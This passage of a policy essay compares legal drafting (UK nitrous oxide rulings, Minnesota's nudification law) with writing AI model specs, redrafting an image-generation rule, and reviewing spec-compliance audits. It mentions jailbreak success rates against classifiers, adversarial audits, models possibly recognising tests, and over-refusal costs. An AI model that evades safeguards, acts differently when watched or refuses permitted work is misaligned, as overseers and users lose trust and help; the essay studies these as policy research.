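British courts faced a similar problem with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which is both a recreational drug and an anaesthetic. The 2016 Act exempted medicinal products as defined in other regulations. According to 25 Bedford Row's *A Highlight of Recent Drugs Case Law* (2018), sellers argued that the gas benefits human health and is therefore a medicine, whatever its maker or buyer intends.

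In August 2017 judges in two trials accepted that nitrous oxide was exempt, although other defendants had already been convicted. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* called the result a "legal lottery". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reported that the government had no plans to tighten the Act.

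The Court of Appeal settled the matter that November, almost 18 months after the Act took effect, in Burnett's *R v Chapman & Ors* (2017). According to the Home Office's summary of the ruling, courts must decide case by case, and canisters not made for medical use and meant purely for recreation are not medicinal products. The exemption now depended on how the gas was made and supplied.

### Checking borrowed definitions

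The nitrous oxide dispute arose partly because Parliament borrowed a definition written for regulating medicines. Borrowing saves work and brings existing case law with it, but the old definition may depend on clauses that the drafter does not copy, or may have been written for a different purpose. Minnesota's nudification law, for instance, took its list of intimate parts from a code on sexual touching.

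A drafter who borrows a definition from an older law can test it on the cases the new law is meant to decide, then ask which parts of the older law limited the definition's scope. This takes an afternoon. Nobody has compared laws drafted with and without such a check, so the evidence for it consists of failures it would probably have revealed.

### Matching breadth to the sanction

British drug law now has two levels, which let it cover new drugs quickly while reserving the harshest penalties for those with evidence of serious harm. Supplying a drug that meets the broad definition in the 2016 Act carries up to seven years in prison, but possessing it is an offence only in a custodial institution. Officials can move a drug to the older law when they have evidence that it is seriously harmful. Possession is a crime under that law, and the maximum penalties are higher. They moved 29 drugs in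 June 2017 alone.

American fentanyl law combines a broad definition with severe penalties. Mandatory minimum sentences apply to some offences involving any substance in the class, including those whose effects nobody knows. Congress's auditor, the GAO (2021), had described a faster way to remove harmless substances as one possible change, but Congress passed the permanent ban without including it.

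An AI company has a similar range of sanctions. Refusing a single request does a user little harm, so the definition used for refusals can be broad. The definition for closing an account should be narrower, and the one for reporting a user to the police should be the narrowest. If the company uses a single definition for all three, it must either refuse too little or punish too much. With several definitions, however, staff and models can apply the wrong one.

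### Methods for rules that AI models apply

OpenAI published five principles in March 2026 for writing model spec content:

- Rules should be clear and precise. "Be honest" is a good value, but it doesn't tell a model what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth, so the text should name such conflicts and resolve them.
- Rules should have substance. Given a realistic prompt, one person should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule.
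- Examples should address the hardest conflicts and take a position on them.
- Examples should contain no stray ambiguity that distracts from the point.
- The whole document should be consistent and well organised.

The second principle also works as an easy test. If two colleagues can't agree on whether an obvious answer breaks the rule, the rule is not ready. The principles come from OpenAI's experience, and the company has not reported comparing rules written with and without them.

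*Paired examples* put a compliant response next to a violation of the same rule. In one of OpenAI's pairs, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan, while the violation lectures the user about ethics. The pair shows that disapproving of a legal industry is no reason to withhold help.

A good pair of examples differs only in the feature that matters. For intimate images, a verified clinic and an anonymous user might request the same surgical preview. If the anonymous user's request were also cruder, a model might learn to judge tone instead. Pairs reduce both loopholes and overreach near the boundary they illustrate, but a bad example can override a good rule, as Meta's guidelines on children showed. OpenAI uses a small number of examples and covers unusual cases with larger test sets.

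*Reasons* given with a rule, like those in Anthropic's constitution, help a model with cases that no example covers. But a model can also use them to justify extending the rule, or ignoring it when the reason seems not to apply. A drafter can limit this by specifying which parts of the rule the reasons may affect. For example, the reasons might guide how a model interprets "sexual" but never how it interprets the age limit.

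*Ranked authority* settles conflicts between rules. He et al. compare it to the clause in the US Constitution that puts federal law above conflicting state law. They contrast it with a public exercise in drafting AI principles, where participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races and religions and that it should not be trained on diversity, equity and inclusion principles.

If a spec ranks its ban on intimate images above its permission to transform material a user supplies, the model should refuse to crop a leaked nude. But ranking can't resolve a conflict between two rules of equal rank, and if the higher rule is too broad, it will override lower rules in cases where they should apply.

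*Paired descriptions* serve a similar purpose for the classifiers that screen requests and outputs. The developer describes an allowed class of content next to the prohibited one, and a model generates training examples of both. Anthropic used this method in its Constitutional Classifiers (2025), which were designed to block help with chemical and other weapons. Its rules allowed recipes for mustard, for instance, but prohibited recipes for mustard gas.

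In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. These results are the best numerical evidence for any AI-specific method, but they reflect the whole system, not just how the rules were drafted. They also may not carry over to intimate images, because consent can determine whether an intimate image is prohibited but has no bearing on a weapons recipe. A description such as "nude images with consent" would be little use to a classifier that receives only the image, since the image alone doesn't establish consent.

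### Redrafting one rule in four steps

Suppose a company that runs an image generator starts with the rule "No nude images of real people". The company wants to protect people from images that undress or sexualise them without their consent. It does not object to nudity itself and wants to leave room for satire.

The company first adds "without that person's consent" to the rule, because the original wording blocks the woman in case G from editing her own photograph even though nobody there needs protection. The addition also permits the surgeon's preview in case H.

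The second step is to define what the image shows. Case B, the bikini edit, escapes a rule against "nude" images because a woman in a bikini isn't nude. The company replaces "nude" with a list of body parts, adds underwear and swimwear, and ends with a general clause covering anything else a reasonable viewer would consider sexual. To avoid blocking someone who brightens a holiday photo, it exempts swimwear that the person shown is already wearing in a photograph the user supplied. The definition doesn't cover the shirtless politician in case D, as long as the list includes only female breasts and the image shows him wearing trousers.

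**Step 3: realism.** The rule still covers case E, the nude caricature of a politician, because the politician hasn't consented. The company adds a realism test, borrowed from Minnesota, that limits the rule to depictions in which the body could pass for the person's own. It also tells the model to ignore labels and captions, so that printing "AI-generated" on a fake does not exempt it. An explicit cartoon of a colleague now falls outside this rule, so the company has to deal with it under its ban on harassment.

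**Step 4: evidence of consent.** The last change addresses a loophole that step 1 created. In a version of case A, a man uploads a colleague's photograph and writes "this is me". The company borrows the idea behind the 2018 drug amendment and adds a rule that a user's statement does not establish consent by itself.

The finished rule might read:

> This rule protects people from realistic images that undress or sexualise them without their consent. It is not meant to ban nudity or prevent satire. Do not create or edit an image of a real person that shows: (a) their genitals, buttocks or female breasts, bare or visible through clothing; (b) them in underwear, swimwear or clothing of a similar cut, unless they already wear it in a photograph the user supplied; or (c) them in a sexual act, or in other clothing or a pose that a reasonable viewer would consider sexual. The rule applies only if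 a viewer who did not know the image's origin could take the body for the person's own. Ignore labels and captions when deciding this. The rule does not apply if the person has consented. A user's statement is not enough to establish consent, but verification by an approved business, such as a clinic, is.

| Case | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| A, nudified photograph | Inside | Inside, even if the user claims consent |
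| B, bikini | Outside | Inside |
| C, head covering | Outside | Outside |
| D, shirtless politician | Outside | Outside |
| E, nude caricature | Inside | Outside |
| F, invented adult | Outside | Outside |
| G, editing one's own photograph | Inside | Inside, unless an approved business has verified her consent |
| H, surgeon's preview | Inside | Outside, if the clinic is approved |

Case G is almost unchanged, because the company still can't distinguish the woman from the man who lies. Case C is still not covered, because hair isn't on the list and most viewers don't see it as sexual. To protect the woman in the headscarf, a company would need to add her case explicitly and widen the stated purpose.

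The rule still overreaches in places. For example, it blocks a realistic picture of two governors as sumo wrestlers, because their buttocks are visible.

### Does detail invite gaming?

One objection to the finished rule is that it is about thirty times as long as the first, and evaders can study every added phrase. Zencense could choose its next ingredient because the government published exactly which ones were illegal. Similarly, a user who reads clause (b) will look for a garment with a different cut. On this view, a short, vague rule is safer because nobody knows exactly what it prohibits.

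The drug cases support only part of this objection. A bare list clearly encouraged substitution. But McFadden's labels were aimed at a law with a broad general standard, so vagueness did not stop people from looking for gaps. Vagueness also did not help the owners of the Gitter Done, who tried to find out whether their product was legal and were convicted anyway.

Vague wording does even less to stop people from evading an AI model's rules. An unclear law can deter a drug seller because he may go to prison if he guesses wrong, but someone testing an image generator can usually try again a minute later and will soon learn what the model refuses, whether or not the company has published its rules. Account bans make each attempt riskier, but they do so equally well when the rules are detailed.

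OpenAI also argues for detailed rules because, if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse and people would have no text to dispute. More capable models would not remove this problem, because intelligence alone does not settle which tradeoffs are right. The company also thinks that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models act more independently.

Published detail is most harmful when it helps people evade the rules and honest users don't need it. A company can publish its definition of prohibited content and keep its enforcement settings private. A swimwear shop needs to know that the company restricts swimwear edits of real people, but not the score at which a classifier blocks an image or which misspellings the filter catches.

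## Testing and revising a definition

A drafter can test a definition before it takes effect. The basic method is to list boundary cases, decide from the rule's purpose whether the definition should cover each one, and compare those answers with what the wording covers. The drafter should keep the same cases through every revision, because an edit that fixes one case can change the result for another.

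Legislators made edits of this kind to Minnesota's nudification bill. The version introduced in February 2025, reproduced in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025), covered images "altered to reveal" an intimate part and took its definition of that term from section 604.32 of state law. The enacted version also covers generated images and takes the definition from the criminal sexual conduct code, which includes the inner thigh. Testing the same cases against both versions would have shown legislators which results changed and let them decide whether they wanted those changes.

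### Three definitions, eight cases

The table below scores the federal definition of a digital forgery, Minnesota's definition of "nudify" and the redrafted company rule. The scores assume the redraft's stated purpose, which is to protect people from realistic images that undress or sexualise them without their consent, while leaving nudity and satire alone. They also assume that the tool works automatically, and that cases G and H involve turning a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. "Open" means a careful reader could defend either answer.

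| Case | What the purpose requires | Federal "digital forgery" | Minnesota | Redrafted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nudified photograph | Inside | Inside, but open if seen from behind | Inside | Inside |
| B, bikini | Inside | Outside, but open if the pose is lascivious | Inside | Inside |
| C, head covering | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| D, shirtless politician | Outside | Outside | Open | Outside |
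| E, nude caricature | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| F, invented adult | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| G, editing one's own photograph | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside, unless an approved business has verified her consent |
| H, surgeon's preview | Outside | Inside | Inside | Outside, if the clinic is approved |

The federal definition has one loophole, the bikini edit, and is too broad in G and H. Congress dealt with G and H elsewhere in the Act by making lack of consent a separate element of the crime. A company that copied the definition into its usage policy without the consent element would make its policy too broad in the same way.

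Minnesota's definition has no loophole in these eight cases, but it is too broad in cases G and H and does not settle case D. In a brief, the Minnesota Attorney General makes two replies on satire, which support opposite answers to D.

The redraft does best, though it wrongly covers one case. This is expected, because each of its clauses was written in response to one of these cases. The scores also depend on the definition's purpose. If that purpose required the definition to cover C, all three texts would fail that case.

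### Cases the drafter has not seen

A fairer test uses cases that the drafters did not use when writing the definition. One way to find them is to have some readers look only for harmful images that the wording misses and others look only for overreach. A reader asked to find both is likely to concentrate on whichever worries them more.

In the litigation over Minnesota's law, xAI had every reason to look for overreach, and its examples included pictures of politicians in a boxing ring and in a reflecting pool. Neither side had much reason to look for loopholes. The attorney general was defending the law and simply asserted in the brief that it is not underinclusive, although the law does not cover an edit that changes only a woman's pose.

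The redrafted rule has problems of both kinds that the eight cases don't reveal. A reader looking for escapes might notice that it doesn't mention sexual fluids, so it arguably doesn't cover a picture of a clothed colleague with semen on her face, although the federal list does. The rule also refers only to images, so a user could ask for a video instead.

An archivist who wants to colourise a historical photograph of naked prisoners is a possible test for overreach. The rule forbids editing any realistic image of a real person that shows bare buttocks, and its exemption for what a photograph already shows applies only to swimwear and similar clothing. Minnesota's definition handles this case better because it covers only intimate parts that the original image did not show.

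Extending the exemption to nudity would help the archivist, but it would also let a man crop a leaked nude of his former partner. The company could instead exempt only restoring colour and repairing damage. That would still help the archivist and give the man little that he wants, though he might use it to sharpen a blurred picture.

Whatever the company decides, these cases should be added to the fixed set, and the next round of testing will need new ones. The people or models that will apply the rule should also try the cases using only its text. If they disagree, the wording is unclear. They may also all agree on the wrong answer, which can be detected only by comparing their answers with the list of intended ones.

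### Why rare violations make overreach costly

Once a rule is in use, a company should count missed violations and wrongful refusals separately. Suppose an image editor receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5% are prohibited. Its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests. These figures are illustrative.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
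| Legitimate requests | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

About two-thirds of the requests the filter blocks are legitimate. It wrongly blocks only a small share of legitimate requests, but there are 199 of them for every prohibited one.

A single accuracy score would hide this. The filter classifies 98.98% of requests correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.5%, because it would misclassify only the 5,000 violations.

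Blocking about two legitimate requests for each violation stopped may still be justified, because a nudified photograph usually does far more harm than a refused edit. Stricter settings can be much harder to justify. If the company raised the share of violations caught to 99%, and the share of legitimate requests blocked rose to 3% as a result, it would stop another 200 violations and block another 19,900 legitimate requests, or about 100 for each extra violation stopped.

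The problem shrinks when violations are common. If 5% of requests were prohibited, the original filter would stop 47,500 violations and wrongly block 9,500 legitimate requests. By one estimate, 65% of images on Grok in early January 2026 were sexualised, so worries about overreach were a weak reason to delay a filter there.

Wrongful blocks are also much easier to find than missed violations. In the original example, a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests would contain roughly 680 mistakes, while a sample of 1,000 allowed requests would most likely contain none. A company therefore needs reports from victims and deliberate attempts to evade the rule to find the loopholes that spot-checks of ordinary traffic would miss.

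Reviewers have to base these counts on the purpose of the rule. Suppose 20,000 of the requests come from shoppers trying swimwear on photographs of themselves, and the company's definition prohibits such edits. A filter that blocks all 20,000 makes no errors under that definition. Reviewers will find the overreach only if they ask whether the rule was meant to stop those shoppers.

### Audits of whether models follow their specs

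In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow their developers' written rules in general. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for 118 statements from documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They selected 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. Three AI judges decided whether each response complied with the statement.

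*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of its spec, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses. In one prompt, a business has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so replying with one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a seven-point scale, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. The grader's input includes the full spec and a short note on what compliance means for that prompt.

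Both of these audits use fairly direct prompts. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, puts models under more pressure. It splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's spec into 197, then has an AI agent try to provoke violations over long conversations. A separate search looks for failures that a single message can trigger. The audit checks suspected violations against the relevant document before counting them.

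| Audit | Measure | Results on the developer's own document |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Responses that comply | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 84%, GPT-4.1 74%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | Responses that comply | GPT-4o 72%, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Violation rate | Claude Sonnet 4 15.0%, Sonnet 4.6 2.0%; GPT-4o 11.7%, GPT-5.2 3.6% |

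Both 2026 audits found that newer models generally follow their specs better. The earlier audit found the opposite in several comparisons. For example, GPT-4o followed OpenAI's spec better than the later GPT-4.1. The developers have since replaced all the models in the table.

The percentages depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple prompts but had a violation rate of only 11.7% under adversarial pressure in the other audit. This is probably because OpenAI's grader fails any response that falls somewhat short of the ideal, including in style, while the other audit counts only confirmed violations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking their absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

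The scores have other limitations. Ahmed and colleagues give GPT-4.1's score as 79% in their introduction and 74% in their results. They judged Gemini by the rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot from 2022. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. The 2.0% rate for Sonnet 4.6 represents only about four violations. The adversarial audit could not show whether the newer models improved because they were trained on the specs, because their training was better in general, or because they recognised that they were being tested.

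### What an audit of compliance misses

An audit scores a model against the written rule, so a model can get a perfect score by following a bad definition. An audit based on Minnesota's definition would mark a model correct for refusing the surgeon's request, while one based on the federal definition would accept a generated image of a colleague in a bikini.

A model can also break a rule's wording while serving its purpose. Under OpenAI's 2025 spec, models had to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and avoid any that could cause injury if it was wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found that models scored badly on this rule, in one example because they had explained how to perform CPR in an emergency. The researchers discovered this by reading the judges' explanations, since the scores alone suggested that the models were failing to help people in danger.

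An audit based on a spec's text also can't test a rule that the spec lacks. OpenAI's October 2025 spec did not name fake intimate images in its instructions, so a test with a prompt for every clause could have omitted nudification. The audits' published scores cover text and the use of software tools, and Guo and Wolfe say that OpenAI tests its rules on images separately. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond if asked to undress a colleague in a photograph.

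Parts of OpenAI's method could still help test a definition. Its researchers write sample responses to each prompt, and people label them as compliant or not. If the grader's verdict differs from a label, the researchers work out whether the explanatory note, the grader's reading or the label is wrong. A company could do the same with pairs of requests on either side of its rule on intimate images.

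The company could also run the grader with and without the explanatory notes. If the grader reaches the intended answer only with the notes, the rule's wording does not convey the intended meaning by itself. Guo and Wolfe mention this use of the notes but leave it for later work. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) concerns a related check, in which a model looks for inconsistencies in the spec.

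Publishing compliance scores may make rules worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show good results could make their specs vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A rule to "handle intimate content responsibly" would be easy to satisfy, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. Publishing the boundary cases and their intended answers along with the scores would make it harder to weaken specs in these ways.

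### Keeping a record of rulings

Testing won't settle every case in advance, so the people who apply a rule need a record of earlier decisions to build on. A useful entry describes the request, the disputed element of the definition, the decision and the reason for it. It should also give the version of the rule, so that later readers can check whether the decision still applies.

Recording the reason for a decision helps reviewers treat similar cases consistently. For example, one reviewer might decide that a leotard counts as "clothing of a similar cut" to swimwear because it exposes the same parts of the body. The next reviewer can apply that reason to a gymnast's uniform and reach the same answer. If the record contained only the word "blocked", the second reviewer would have to start again. The Eighth Circuit similarly gave no explanation when it paused Minnesota's law, so legislators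 and other companies can't tell from the order which part of the law, if any, troubled the judges.

OpenAI compares its spec to a constitution combined with case law, and the spec's few worked examples resemble rulings. Chan suggests that developers also publish reports of significant violations and link each report to the relevant part of the spec. Reports about intimate images would have to describe the image without showing it or identifying the victim.

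Following earlier rulings makes decisions consistent, but it also spreads mistakes. Meta's example about romantic conversations with children could have spread one this way. Someone needs the authority to overturn a ruling, and reviewers need to be able to question it without having to ignore it. If reviewers keep disputing the same element, the drafter should rewrite the rule instead of adding more rulings.

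### How quickly each text can change

Legislatures can move quickly when they want to, as Massachusetts did the day after *Robertson*. Minnesota's nudification bill took more than 14 months from introduction to signature, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606* and the attorney general's brief, but almost a year of that passed before it got a committee hearing. It became law 11 weeks after the hearing.

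Within two weeks of the governor signing the new law, another act had changed its provisions on grants, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House dated 21 May. That act did not change the definition. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill posted the day after the signing, used much the same definition of "nudify" for a proposed crime. If the bill passed in that form, any flaw in the definition would carry over into criminal law, where mistakes do more damage.

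A court can suspend a law before any court has clarified its definitions. The appeals court paused Minnesota's law less than ten weeks after xAI sued, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the company appealed on the same day it lost in the district court. No court has yet interpreted "intimate part" or "original unaltered image", so the case has not made the definition any clearer.

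A company can change its spec whenever it likes. OpenAI published versions in May 2024, February 2025 and April 2025, and has published several more since. Changing the model takes longer. OpenAI usually writes its spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a user may read a new rule while the model still follows the old one. When the spec and the model conflict, OpenAI may correct either one. A statute has no such lag once it takes effect, although police and platforms may take time to learn what it requires.

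### Who can dispute a reading

| | Statute | Company's model spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the text | The legislature | The company |
| Who can dispute a reading | Someone with a legal stake in the case | Staff can propose changes, and the public can send feedback |
| Who decides | A judge who did not write the text | The company that wrote it |
| Reasons for the decision | Usually given | At the company's discretion |
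| Appeal | To a higher court | None outside the company |

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the spec or propose a change, and representatives of many departments approve the final text. The company says that public feedback has led to many changes. OpenAI probably finds an awkward rule sooner this way than a court would, because nobody has to be sued or prosecuted first. But a member of the public who objects to a rule has no right to an answer, and the company that judges the objection also would bear any burden of accepting it.

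Courts are more independent but harder to reach. The shopper who wants to see herself in a swimsuit would need a lawyer and a legal stake of her own to challenge Minnesota's law. xAI has tried to assert the interests of users like her, but the state disputes xAI's right to do so.

The person in the photograph has the least say in how a company revises its definition. A user whose request the model refuses can complain or rephrase it, but a woman whose picture someone else uploads may not have an account and may never learn that the model misapplied the rule. Minnesota's law gives her the right to sue. A company could give her similar recourse by accepting complaints from non-customers, having someone outside the company decide them, and adding the decisions to the record its reviewers follow.
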